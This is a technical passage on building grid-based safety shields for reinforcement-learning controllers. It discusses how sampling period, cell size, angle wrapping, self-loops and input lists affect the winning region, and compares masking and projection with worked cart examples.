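An angle creates an artificial edge because two values that differ by a full turn describe the same physical state. For the vehicle in the maze, Rungger and Zamani divide the heading into 35 cells of 0.2 radians, covering −3.5 to 3.5. The grid extends 0.36 radians past −π and π, slightly more than the 0.34 that the vehicle can turn in one period, but a vehicle that keeps turning left still reaches the edge. There the abstraction removes the left turn, even though it is harmless.

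The controller can also lose the shield's guarantee if it converts every heading to the range from −π to π before looking it up. A vehicle that turns to 3.3 is then looked up at −2.98, but the shield guarantees only that the cell at 3.3 is in the winning region. A sound alternative is to look up both values and allow any input that either entry allows. The chosen input then leads to a winning cell under at least one of the two values, so the controller can do the same at the next step.

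Reissig and colleagues remove the edge by treating a cell and all its copies, shifted by multiples of 2π, as a single cell, which is possible if the dynamics repeat after a full turn. A transition exists if the reachable set meets any of the copies. In code, one computes the successor box without wrapping and then reduces the heading index modulo the number of cells. The cells have to fit the circle exactly, so Reissig and colleagues use 35 heading cells, each 2π/35 ≈ 0.18 radians wide. That is as many as in the grid with an edge, but each cell is 10% narrower.

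Wrapping is correct only if the system returns to the same state. A robot arm with a cable through its joint may have to stop after one and a half turns. Its angle then needs a grid over the whole permitted range, and the edges of that range are real limits.

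## Choosing the sampling period together with the cell size

In a real system, shortening the sampling period keeps every manoeuvre available and adds new ones, because a controller can hold an input for two periods of 0.1 s instead of one of 0.2 s. On a grid, however, sampling the cart more often can shrink its winning region, and with badly matched cells the region disappears. This is why Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, double the sampling period τ whenever they double the cell size η.

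### Cells that overlap their own image

With a sampling period of τ = 0.1 s and velocity cells 0.2 m/s wide, one period of full braking lowers the cart's speed by 0.1 m/s, or half a cell. This maps the cell [1.0, 1.2) to [0.9, 1.1), which overlaps the original cell. The opponent in the safety game can therefore keep the abstract cart in [1.0, 1.2) no matter how long it brakes. A real cart under full braking leaves that range after at most two steps.

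The same happens in every velocity row, including the slowest one, [0, 0.2). A cart at 0.1 m/s or more is still in this row after one period of braking and has moved forward by at least 5 mm. Coasting and accelerating also keep some carts in the row while moving them forward. Whatever the agent does, the opponent can therefore push the cart into the wall, so the winning region is empty. Finer position cells do not help, because the 5 mm is actual motion rather than a rounding error.

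In general, if braking lowers the speed by Δ in one period and the velocity cells have width w, the opponent has to give up only

$$w\left\lfloor \frac{\Delta}{w} \right\rfloor$$

per period, where the brackets mean rounding down. For Δ = 0.1 m/s, cells of 0.2 m/s give zero and cells of 0.08 m/s give 0.08, as if the brakes had lost a fifth of their force. Cells of 0.1 or 0.05 m/s give the full 0.1.

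However, even a small disturbance spoils an exact match. If a disturbance can change the speed by up to d in one period, Δ − d replaces Δ in the formula, which then gives zero for 0.1 m/s cells whenever d is positive. With d = 0.01 m/s, the right width is 0.09 m/s, or that width divided by a whole number. Closed cells, as in SCOTS, have the same effect as a tiny disturbance because the image ends exactly on a grid line, so they must be slightly narrower than the exact match.

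### Every step costs a rounding

The earlier comparison varied the width of the position cells and kept τ at 0.1 s. Here the position cells stay 10 cm wide and τ varies, with the velocity cells matched to the period (w = τ in the cart's units). The fastest state in the k-th velocity row above zero advances τ²(k − ½) metres in one braking step, and the abstraction rounds this up to whole cells. A cart that starts just under 1 m/s takes 1/τ steps to stop.

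| τ (s) | Real advances (cm) | Rounded up (cm) | Abstract braking distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9, 4.6, …, 0.1 | 20 × 10 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.5, 8.5, …, 0.5 | 10 × 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 18, 14, 10, 6, 2 | 20 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 10 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 37.5, 12.5 | 40 + 20 | 0.6 |

In every row, the real cart travels 50 cm before it stops. At τ = 0.05 s, it never crosses a whole position cell in one step, but the opponent can move the abstract cart forward by one cell at every step, so the abstract cart can travel at 2 m/s until it stops. At τ = 0.01 s, stopping would take 100 steps, and the abstract cart could use the entire 10 m track.

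Position cells of width τ²/2 remove the rounding, as the 5 mm cells did at τ = 0.1 s. This grid has (10 ÷ (τ²/2)) × (4 ÷ τ) = 80/τ³ cells, which is 640 for τ = 0.5 s, 10,000 for 0.2 s and 80,000 for 0.1 s. Halving the period multiplies the number of cells by eight, even though the cart's state has only two dimensions.

### What a long period costs

The first disadvantage of a longer period appears when the agent wants to do something other than brake. If the agent accelerates, the cart must keep accelerating for a full period before it can start to brake. From just under 1 m/s, accelerating for one period and then braking to a stop takes 0.5 + 2τ + τ² metres of free track.

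| τ (s) | The cart needs (m) | The shield requires, with 10 cm cells (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.5 |

At τ = 1 s, the shield is no more cautious than the real cart requires, but the slow reactions add far more to the distance the cart must keep from the wall when accelerating than rounding did. The shield allows acceleration closest to the wall at τ = 0.2 s, although this period is not the best for either the real cart or the accuracy of the grid.

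Matched velocity cells also widen as τ increases. At τ = 1 s, a cart moving at 0.05 m/s is in the same row as carts moving at almost 1 m/s. It could stop within about a millimetre, but the shield requires half a metre. Cells of width τ/5 would separate the slow cart from the fast ones and still match the braking, but there would be five times as many cells.

For many systems, the successor box grows much faster with τ than the cart's does. *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions* (Weber, Rungger and Reissig, 2017) derives a formula for the average number of successors from the growth bound. For the hanging pendulum, the formula gives an average of 4.4 successors at τ = 0.1 and 70 at τ = 2, compared with 13.8 at τ = 1.

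### Violations between samples

A long period also leaves more time for an accident to happen between samples and go unrecorded. Brorholt and colleagues define a safe run only by its states at the decision points. Hsu and colleagues call this common practice and say it assumes that τ and the cell sizes leave no "holes" between the cells a trajectory visits.

The cart's first grid, with τ = 1 s and velocity cells of 1 m/s, happened to be safe between samples, but a finer grid may not be. With velocity cells of 0.5 m/s and position cells of 10 cm, the cell with p in [9.9, 10) and v in [0, 0.5) belongs to the winning region, because one second of braking brings every cart in it back to a position below 10 m. But a cart that starts at 9.95 m and 0.4 m/s turns round at 10.03 m, 3 cm inside the wall. It is back at 9.85 m by the next sample, so a check made only at the samples misses the collision.

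One remedy is to shrink the safe set before building the abstraction. If the cart starts at speed v and reverses within the period, its turning point lies v²/2 beyond its starting position and (τ − v)²/2 beyond its final one. The smaller of these distances is largest at v = τ/2, so a margin of τ²/8 is enough, which is 12.5 cm for τ = 1 s and just over 1 mm for τ = 0.1 s. For any system whose state never moves faster than some M, a cruder margin of Mτ/2 suffices, because every moment lies within τ/2 of a sample. This margin also prevents a fast vehicle from passing through a narrow post between two samples, but for the cart it would be 1 m at τ = 1 s.

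Alternatively, the tool can check the whole motion by enclosing the reachable states at several instants within the period and enlarging each box to cover the time until the next. It rejects the input if any box touches an unsafe cell. The successor set still contains only the cells reachable at time τ, so the game gets no larger. Girard, Gössler and Mouelhi (2016) build a similar check into the model in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems Using Multiscale Symbolic Models*. Each transition includes the continuous trajectory that produced it, and for a plain safety task the transition counts as safe only if the entire trajectory stays in the safe set.

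### The condition for incrementally stable systems

For systems whose trajectories converge, *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (Girard, Pola and Tabuada, 2008) gives an explicit rule linking the sampling period to the grid. The rule applies to lattice models with a precision ε, like CoSyMA's.

The argument tracks a distance function V(x, y) between the real state x and the model's state y, which shrinks at rate κ in every mode of the system. In the simplest case V lies between |x − y| and c|x − y|, and moving one of the two states by q changes V by at most cq. Let q be the largest rounding error, which is half the diagonal of a lattice cell. If V starts at no more than ε, it is at most e^(−κτ)ε after one period, and rounding to the nearest lattice point then adds up to cq. The error stays below ε for ever if the contraction makes up for the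 rounding:

$$e^{-\kappa\tau}\varepsilon + cq \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q \le \frac{(1-e^{-\kappa\tau})\,\varepsilon}{c}.$$

For short periods, the right-hand side is close to κτε/c, so halving τ halves the permitted cell width and multiplies the number of lattice points in n dimensions by 2ⁿ. For very long periods, the condition approaches q ≤ ε/c, so the lattice never has to be much finer than the precision.

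The paper's main example is a boost DC-DC converter with κ = 0.014, c = 1.0127 and τ = 0.5. These values require q ≤ ε/145, because the effect of the circuit's past state fades so slowly that each period can offset only a tiny rounding error. A precision of 0.026 required 642,001 lattice points. A lattice with a hundred times the spacing has only 85 points, but its precision of 2.6 is too coarse for keeping a current between 1.3 and 1.7.

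Some systems converge only if the controller holds each mode for a minimum time, called the dwell time. The condition then becomes stricter, and each state of the model must also include the current mode and how long it has been active. In the second example, which has two modes and a dwell time of four periods, every lattice point appears eight times, giving the model 7.7 million states. A shorter period would require both a finer lattice and more timer values.

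### Sampling fast only where necessary

At τ = 32 the converter's condition relaxes from ε/145 to about ε/2.8, but a controller that can switch only every 32 time units may be too slow to keep the circuit in range. Fast switching is mostly needed close to the unsafe set. Girard and colleagues therefore let the controller choose whether to hold each mode for τ, τ/2, τ/4 and so on. Each time the duration halves, so does the lattice spacing, and only the short transitions lead to the fine lattices.

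The algorithm searches forward from the initial states and tries the longest durations first. It tries shorter ones only if none of the longer ones is safe, and computes transitions as it needs them. The table compares this model with a uniform model of the same precision, ε = 0.05.

| Converter model | Durations offered | States | Time (s) | Initial states controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 936,000 | 9.2 | 93% |
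| Multiscale | 0.5 to 32 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 92% |

The multiscale controller never used a duration above 4, and only 8% of its transitions used the shortest duration. Computation time still grew with dimension under multiscale sampling. Computing a controller for a building's heating took 0.2 seconds for three rooms, 6 seconds for four and 312 seconds for five.

This makes a shield less permissive. The controller lists only the inputs with the longest safe duration and drops shorter ones that would also be safe, so a learning agent would lose choices that a uniform shield gives it.

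The cart is not incrementally stable, so it needs a version based on over-approximated successor sets. Hsu and colleagues build several layers of this kind, each with twice the cell width and twice the period of the one below. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018) explains that layers with different periods are all abstractions of the real system but not necessarily of one another, so one cannot join them into a single game graph. An earlier algorithm solved the game to the end on each layer, starting with the coarsest, and kept coarse cells only if they formed a safe set among themselves. Hsu and colleagues instead go through all the layers in every round, so a coarse cell can rely on neighbours that only a finer layer can keep safe. In their example of a point circling among obstacles, the coarsest cells now cover almost the whole winning region, and the computation takes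 half as long.

### Self-loops, and when to remove them

A self-loop is a transition from a cell to itself. The cart that never slows down changes position at every step and passes through a different cell each time, so its motion contains no self-loops. Self-loops are harmless in a safety game. A self-loop only adds the condition that the cell itself is in the winning region, which is true of every cell the deletion procedure keeps. Deleting all self-loops therefore changes neither the winning region nor the allowed inputs, provided that the program does not treat an input as unavailable when its successor set becomes empty.

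Liveness requirements, which demand that something eventually happens, are different. If a vehicle has to reach a goal, the opponent can repeat a self-loop for ever and the vehicle never arrives. Peper and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the self-loop is real, because some states stay in the cell for one more step although none stays for good. They remove the loop once they can certify that every trajectory leaves. Starting with R₀ as the whole cell, they compute

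$$R_{k+1} = R_k \cap \mathrm{Box}(f(R_k)),$$

where Box is the smallest axis-aligned box around a set. If some R_k is empty, no trajectory stays in the cell for k steps. Applied to the speed of the braking cart, the sets are [1.0, 1.2), [1.0, 1.1) and then the empty set.

Peper and colleagues' controller is fixed, but an agent in a game could alternate between braking and accelerating and stay in the row indefinitely, so the certificate holds there only while the agent keeps the same input. In the cart's safety problem, two periods of braking always lower the speed by a row, which is an argument for using a single braking step of 0.2 s.

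On the unicycle, which has to reach a goal, only 0.1% of the cells had a self-loop with sampled successors on a 60³ grid, but removing those self-loops raised the verified share of truly safe cells from 24% to 63%. With bounding boxes, removing self-loops raised the share only from 19.2% to 19.6%, perhaps because the opponent could still follow longer cycles of cells. The number of self-loops depends on how far the system moves in one period relative to the cell size. The unicycle moves 2.5 units per period. With bounding boxes, 28% of the cells had a self-loop on a 20³ grid, whose position cells measure 2.5 by 2 units, compared with 1.1% on the 60³ grid.

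When the box computation fails, Peper and colleagues simulate 469 trajectories from the cell. If all of them leave within 50 steps, at least 99% of trajectories do, with 99% confidence. This is weaker than a proof, since trajectories from up to 1% of the cell could still stay forever. Mari, Melatti and colleagues (2011) also consider which self-loops can be removed, for linear hybrid systems, in *Model Based Synthesis of Control Software from System Level Formal Specifications*. The exact answer is undecidable, so they use a sufficient test based on the direction the state moves.

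### A procedure for choosing τ

Control hardware often determines the sampling period T. In the loop that Mari and colleagues describe, the software reads the sensors every T seconds, checks that the state is in the region it can control, computes a command and sends it. The worst-case execution time of these steps must fit within T. For a shielded agent, that time includes evaluating the learned policy and performing the table lookup.

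With τ fixed, the builder starts with the variables that the input drives directly and sizes their cells so that a whole number of them fits in the change guaranteed over one period, after subtracting disturbances. The tolerable loss then determines the other cell widths. For the cart at τ = 0.1 s, stopping from just under 2 m/s takes 20 steps, and each step adds half a position cell to the braking distance the shield requires. If the shield may require 20 cm more than the real braking distance, the position cells can be 2 cm wide, and the grid has 20,000 cells.

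If that is too many cells, the shielded agent can decide on every second clock tick. At τ = 0.2 s, position cells of 4 cm give the same 20 cm of excess with 5,000 cells. Some constructions do not work at every sampling period. For example, the gridded method in *Symbolic Models for Stochastic Switched Systems* (2014) may not apply at a given sampling time, but the paper also offers a method without a grid that always does.

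When τ is free, a builder can start with the longest plausible period. Reaction time limits this period, and the builder can estimate the limit, as in the acceleration table, from the room the real system needs after a full period of the worst input the shield should still allow. The successor box also limits it. A reasonable first guess is the time in which the growth bound doubles the cell's radius, about 0.7 for the pendulum. The builder solves the game at this period with matched cells, then halves τ, matches the cells again and compares both the winning region and the allowed inputs. The inputs matter because a long period may keep a state in the region but allow the agent only to brake there. Once halving τ stops helping or the grid no longer fits in memory, the builder keeps the better of the last two periods, provided it passes a check between samples. If each halving multiplies the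 number of cells by eight, as on the cart's exact grids, all the earlier grids together have about a seventh as many cells as the last one, so the early trials add little computation.

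## Choosing the inputs, and what they leave a learning agent

The cart's controller chooses among accelerations of −1, 0 and 1 m/s², although a real motor could deliver anything in between. The abstraction has successor sets only for these three inputs, each held constant over the sampling period τ. This does not limit an agent that chooses among the same three inputs. But many learning agents output a real number, and the safety proof does not cover most of the numbers they propose.

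An input that lies between two permitted ones is not necessarily safe. For example, a vehicle heading straight for a post may be able to avoid it by steering left or right, but not by going straight. The agent must also hold a permitted input for the whole period.

### Listed inputs or intervals of inputs

The simpler design permits only listed inputs. If the agent proposes anything else, the shield applies the nearest permitted input, say 0 for a proposal of 0.3. The proof needs no change, since the input that reaches the motor always comes from σ(c), but the agent can't use any input between the listed ones. With τ = 0.1 s, the cart's speed can only change in steps of 0.1 m/s, so a cart moving at 0.05 m/s can never come to rest.

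The alternative is to check a whole interval of inputs at once. The builder computes successors for the interval's midpoint and treats any deviation from that midpoint as a disturbance. For an interval of width μ, the cart's acceleration may deviate by up to μ/2, which adds μτ/2 to the velocity radius and μτ²/4 to the position radius. The agent may then choose any input in a permitted interval.

*Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* contains this kind of allowance. For a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu, it adds

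$$\gamma(\mu,\tau) = \mu \int_0^{\tau} \|e^{As}B\|\,ds$$

to the radius of the successor set, where μ is now the largest distance between a real input and the listed one that stands for it. The paper notes that this term disappears if the controller uses only a finite list, and its vehicle example leaves it out.

Using acceleration intervals as inputs can stop the abstraction from guaranteeing that braking slows the cart. With τ = 0.1 s, velocity cells of 0.1 m/s and accelerations in [−1, −0.5] m/s², the velocity cell [0.9, 1.0) maps to [0.8, 0.95). This overlaps the original cell, so the abstract cart may stay there however long it brakes, just as when the velocity cells were too wide for the sampling period. The transition back into the cell is real for a cart braking at 0.5 m/s² but spurious for one braking at 1 m/s². If the game's only inputs are the four intervals of width 0.5 between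 −1 and 1, the same happens in every velocity row, and the winning region is empty.

Halving the velocity cells makes the interval usable again, but only as a half-strength brake. The table shows how much free track the shield requires for a cart moving at just under 1 m/s, with 10 cm position cells. The real cart needs 0.5 m.

| Inputs in the game (m/s²) | Velocity cells (m/s) | Required braking distance (m) |
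|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Four intervals of width 0.5 | 0.1 | No winning region |
| Four intervals of width 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

The last two rows agree because the opponent always picks the weakest braking in the interval.

### Checking intervals after solving the game

A builder can avoid this loss by solving the game with single inputs first and checking intervals afterwards. For each cell c in the winning region W, the builder then permits every interval I with F(c, I) ⊆ W. Any input from such an interval leads back into W, so the proof still holds, and W does not shrink.

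On the cart, this pass recovers all the inputs between neighbouring permitted ones. With τ = 0.1 s and velocity cells of 0.1 m/s, an acceleration in [−1, 0] leads only to cells that −1 or 0 can also reach, even if it varies within that interval during the period. The permitted inputs for a cart in the velocity row [0.9, 1.0) approaching the right-hand wall are then as follows.

| Distance from the front of the cell to the wall (m) | Listed inputs only | With intervals checked afterwards |
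|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.1 to 1.3 | −1, 0 | Anything from −1 to 0 |
| 1.4 or more | −1, 0, 1 | Anything from −1 to 1 |

Other systems may do less well, and the example of the vehicle in front of the post shows why each interval needs its own check. A robustness margin may help to choose the interval widths. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* defines this margin, for each cell and listed input, as the largest perturbation that keeps all successors inside a target set. If the target set is W, the margin would indicate how far the agent may stray from the listed input.

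### Which inputs to list

Adding an input never shrinks the winning region, because a cell stays in the region if any one of its inputs works. Removing an input can shrink the region a great deal. The strongest inputs are the obvious ones to keep, but they are easy to leave out by accident. The vehicle example in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* allows steering angles from −1 to 1 radian but lists only multiples of 0.3, so the largest listed angle is 0.9. This makes the tightest turning radius in the abstraction 24% larger than the vehicle's actual minimum. Placing the list's end points at the physical limits avoids this.

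Leaving out a gentle input can also shrink the winning region. Suppose that the cart's track is only 6 m long, with τ = 1 s and cells of 1 m by 1 m/s. With all three inputs, the winning region contains 16 of the 24 cells, but without coasting it is empty. Coasting is the only input that works in the cell with p in [1, 2) and v in [0, 1), because braking may send the cart backwards too close to the left-hand wall and accelerating may make it too fast to stop before the right-hand one. Without coasting, the deletion procedure removes this cell and its mirror image, then all the remaining cells in two more rounds.

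A real cart doesn't need to coast on this track. If it starts at 3 m and 0.5 m/s and alternates between inputs −1 and 1, it returns to 3 m at every sample. On a 7 m track, the grid doesn't need coasting either, and removing it loses no cells. So it is worth solving the game once with a longer list of inputs before concluding that the cells are too coarse.

Spacing the inputs more finely than the grid can distinguish gains little. For the cart, the useful spacing is the velocity cell's width divided by τ, which is 1 m/s² on the finer grid. Adding an input of −0.5 m/s² therefore helps little. In the row [0.9, 1.0), the shield permits −0.5 only from 1.1 m, the same distance as for coasting, although the real cart needs 0.55 m. Making the finer input useful also requires halving the width of the velocity cells. With five inputs instead of three, this raises the number of cell-input pairs from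 12,000 to 40,000.

The number of state-input pairs grows faster when the system has several inputs, because the list must include every combination of their levels. Four motors with five levels each make 625 combinations. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses five angles of attack and four throttle levels, for a total of 20 actions. With about 10,000 abstract states, that makes about 200,000 pairs to check. A shield that stores one bit per pair grows at the same rate.

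For some monotone systems, as in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, if the maximal safety controller allows an input, it also allows every smaller one. The smallest input alone then determines the winning region, and each cell needs only a threshold instead of a list of allowed inputs. With ten inputs, bisection finds the threshold in at most four checks. The cart would have this property if it only had to avoid the right-hand wall and stay below the upper speed limit, but near the left-hand wall it may have to accelerate.

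### Shielding during training or only afterwards

A finite list suits learning algorithms that choose among discrete actions, because the shield can simply remove the forbidden ones. This is called action masking. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the masked policy as

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in \sigma(c)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in \sigma(c),$$

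and zero for all other actions. If the agent gives −1, 0 and 1 probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the shield forbids 1, the other two become 0.4 and 0.6. Algorithms that learn the value of each action need the mask in a second place. When they estimate the value of the next state, they should take the maximum over permitted actions only, or the agent will count on rewards from actions it can never take.

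The terms *pre-shielding* and *post-shielding* are used in two ways. Brorholt and colleagues distinguish them by time. Their pre-shield is active during training, while their post-shield only corrects the finished agent. Koenighofer and colleagues distinguish them by position. Their pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, and their post-shield overwrites unsafe ones, possibly during training as well. The results below use Brorholt and colleagues' definitions.

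In the cruise-control example, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it, and each car can accelerate, keep its speed or decelerate. Brorholt and colleagues trained one agent under the shield and another without it, then added the same shield to the second. When the shield blocks an action, several safe actions may remain, so they also compared ways of choosing the replacement.

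| Agent | Average cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded during training | 6,912 | – |
| Shielded afterwards, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Shielded afterwards, choice minimizes interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Shielded afterwards, choice minimizes cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Shielded afterwards, agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |

Training under the shield reduced the cost by 39% compared with adding the shield later and replacing blocked actions at random. Even the best replacement rule closed only a small part of the gap. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without a shield may learn an unsafe strategy that the shield then keeps interrupting. They found the same tendency in their other examples. For the bouncing ball, the agent trained under the shield also learned faster and learned a simpler strategy, since it never had to explore unsafe states.

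Both agents had the same grid and actions, so the 39% measures the effect of when the shield was introduced. A finer list of inputs might have changed both costs. Both agents' safety is only statistical, because this shield uses sampled successors.

When a shield overwrites an agent's action during training, the learner can record either the proposed action or the applied one. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the applied action. Krasowski and colleagues think this suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. On-policy algorithms assume that the data come from the current policy, so recording the proposed action may be better for them. With a mask, the proposed and applied actions are the same.

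### Agents with continuous actions

Moving a proposal to the nearest permitted input can make learning harder, because many unsafe proposals end up as the same safe action and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell which was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They compare training with the projection as part of the environment and training with it as the last layer of the policy. In the environment, its effect has to be learned by the critic, the network that estimates how good an action is. In the policy, the learning signal passes through the projection and is partly lost. Aliasing did more harm when the projection was in the policy, though with suitable extra loss terms that version could match or beat the other.

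Their analysis assumes a convex set of safe actions, so that the nearest one is always unique, but a finite list is not convex. On the cart, the shield rounds every proposal between −0.5 and 0.5 to 0, even where all three inputs are permitted, and a proposal of exactly 0.5 is equally close to 0 and 1. The derivative of this rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the learning signal should not have to pass through a grid shield with a finite list.

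*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that aliasing could stop learning altogether even when the shield was treated as part of the environment. Its remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the permitted set, so the agent can learn which way to move. With a finite list of inputs, such a penalty would also punish harmless rounding. If the builder has checked intervals of inputs after solving the game, the builder can limit the penalty to proposals outside them.

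Intervals also permit a continuous form of masking, which stretches or shrinks the agent's whole range to fit the permitted one. If the agent's range is [l, h] and the permitted interval is [l′, h′], the shield applies

$$\tilde{a} = l' + (a - l)\,\frac{h' - l'}{h - l}.$$

If the cart is permitted only [−1, 0], a proposal of 0.5 becomes −0.25. Krasowski and colleagues, who proposed this formula, require the two ranges to have the same centre. That would rule out braking here, because the only interval centred on 0 that fits inside [−1, 0] is the point 0. But the formula does not depend on that condition, and *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends masking from intervals to more general sets. One drawback on a grid is that the effect of a proposal can change abruptly at cell boundaries. A proposal of 0.5 accelerates the cart when the front of the cell is 1.4 m from the wall, but brakes it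 when the front is 1.3 m away.

Research on projection and research on grid shields seem to have rarely drawn on each other. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds a shield for finite action sets and leaves continuous actions to future work, suggesting either an optimizer over the action set or a list of candidate actions that adapts to the state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also requires a separate abstraction step before its shield can handle continuous states or actions.

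### Shields that need no list of inputs

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield for collision avoidance that needs neither a grid of states nor a list of inputs. An engineer writes the safety requirements as logical formulas over real numbers. Before deployment, a program checks that for every possible observation, at least one action satisfies the formulas. During operation, the shield tests each proposed action against them. If the action fails, an optimizer searches for the closest safe one, and if the optimizer runs out of time, a solver supplies any safe action.

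They tested the shield on a robot that navigates among unknown obstacles using distance sensors. The table shows the share of runs that reached the target and the share that ended in a collision, for a fully trained agent with and without its distance readings. The loop rule stops the robot from repeating an action in the same place.

| Shield | Trained agent: success / collision | Agent without sensors: success / collision |
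|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 3% | 22% / 78% |
| Collision rules | 87% / 0% | 40% / 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 90% / 0% | 47% / 1% |
| The same, with the closest safe action | 92% / 0% | 69% / 1% |

Having the shield choose the closest safe action made little difference to the trained agent but helped the blind one a lot, probably because the shield corrected the blind agent far more often. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining 1% of collisions to obstacles that the sensors missed.

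The check before deployment proved that one version of the loop rule leaves the robot without a safe action in some situations, though none of these occurred in 500 test episodes.

This method requires the safety-relevant dynamics to be known and deterministic, and the check is guaranteed to finish only for a restricted class of formulas. Kim and colleagues also list real-time operation as an unsolved problem, whereas a grid shield only looks up a table entry. Their robot moves a chosen distance in each step and has no momentum, so rules about the next step are enough to prevent collisions. The cart has momentum, so the check would fail unless the engineer excluded states from which the cart can no longer stop in time, for instance with a condition on braking distance. That condition is a short formula for the cart. If nobody can describe a system's safe states in advance, the engineer would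 first have to compute them, as the safety game on a grid does.

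## Predicting the number of cells and transitions

A grid shield needs a successor set for every pair of a cell and an input. A builder can estimate the size of the whole abstraction before running any tool, as the number of cells times the number of inputs times the average number of successors per pair. The input list gives the number of inputs. If dimension i runs from a_i to b_i, the number of cells is

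$$N = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{b_i - a_i}{\eta_i},$$

so halving every side of the cells multiplies N by 2ⁿ. The table shows what this means for 100 cells per dimension. One bit per cell is the least that an uncompressed winning region takes up.

| Dimensions | Cells | Memory at one bit per cell | Factor for halving every side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1.25 kB | 4 |
| 3 | 1 million | 125 kB | 8 |
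| 4 | 100 million | 12.5 MB | 16 |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 125 GB | 64 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 12.5 million TB | 1,024 |

The state of a mechanical system includes a velocity for every coordinate, so even a drone that moves in three directions and never turns already has six state variables.

### How many successors to expect

The average number of successors is harder to guess than the number of cells, but it follows from the growth bound. Weber and colleagues start from a bound of the form exp(Lτ)r + v, where r is the cell's radius and v the contribution of the disturbance. In dimension i, the box around the simulated end point then has the width

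$$b_i = \sum_j \exp(L\tau)_{ij}\,\eta_j + 2v_i.$$

Placed at random, the box touches 1 + b_i/η_i cells in that dimension on average, because it touches every cell whose midpoint lies within half a cell of it. With the two corrections for sensor errors of up to z, multiplying over all dimensions gives

$$E(\eta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\eta_i}\Bigl(p_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,\eta_j\Bigr),$$

with A = I + exp(Lτ) and p = 2(Az + v). The matrix A describes how cell widths spread into one another, and p collects everything that does not depend on cell size. The formula assumes that the end point is equally likely to fall anywhere within a cell, independently in each dimension.

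For the cart, exp(Lτ) has ones on the diagonal and τ in the upper right corner. With τ = 0.1 s and a spacing of 0.1 in both dimensions,

$$E = (2 + 0.1)\times 2 = 4.2.$$

The grid has 4,000 cells and the cart has three inputs, so the estimate of about 50,000 transitions amounts to about four successors per cell and input. The true average is 2.1 with half-open cells and 6.3 with closed ones, because the velocity cells match the braking exactly and the edges of the box always fall on grid lines. The formula is likely to be off by a similar factor whenever the cells are matched to the dynamics.

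The vehicle in the maze is a more typical case. Its grid has 51 × 51 × 35 = 91,035 cells, and seven speeds and seven steering angles make 49 inputs. E averages 9.4 over these inputs, so the predicted number of transitions is 42 million. Rungger and Zamani counted 37.3 million. The edge of the grid probably explains most of the shortfall, since SCOTS stores no transitions for an input that may lead off the grid.

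### What halving the cells does to the transitions

Without disturbances or sensor errors, p is zero and E depends only on the ratios between the cell's sides, so shrinking all sides by the same factor leaves E unchanged. Halving every side then multiplies both the number of cells and the number of transitions by 2ⁿ.

A disturbance has a fixed size, so it covers more cells when the cells are smaller. Suppose gusts can change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s². Over 0.1 s, this adds 0.01 m/s to the velocity radius and 0.0005 m to the position radius, which gives p = (0.001, 0.02).

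| Spacing (m and m/s) | Cells | E | Transitions | Growth from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 4.6 | 56,000 | – |
| 0.05 | 16,000 | 5.1 | 244,000 | 4.4 |
| 0.025 | 64,000 | 6.0 | 1.15 million | 4.7 |
| 0.0125 | 256,000 | 7.8 | 6.0 million | 5.2 |
| 0.00625 | 1,024,000 | 11.8 | 36 million | 6.0 |

Once the cells are much smaller than the disturbance in every dimension, halving the cell width doubles every factor of E. Each halving then multiplies both the number of cells and the number of successors per cell by 2ⁿ, so the number of transitions grows by a factor of 4ⁿ, which is 16 for the cart and 4,096 in six dimensions. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) states that the transition relation grows with the square of the number of cells. By this formula, growth approaches that rate only as the grid becomes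 fine, and it is close to linear on grids that are coarse compared with the disturbance.

### The same number of cells in better proportions

E depends on the shape of the cells as well as their size, so two grids with the same number of cells can have very different numbers of transitions. Weber and colleagues therefore fix the volume of a cell and choose the side lengths that minimize E. Taking logarithms of the side lengths makes the problem convex, so a standard solver finds the best proportions, even with upper and lower limits on each side. If the growth bound differs between inputs or regions, the solver minimizes the sum of the corresponding values of E.

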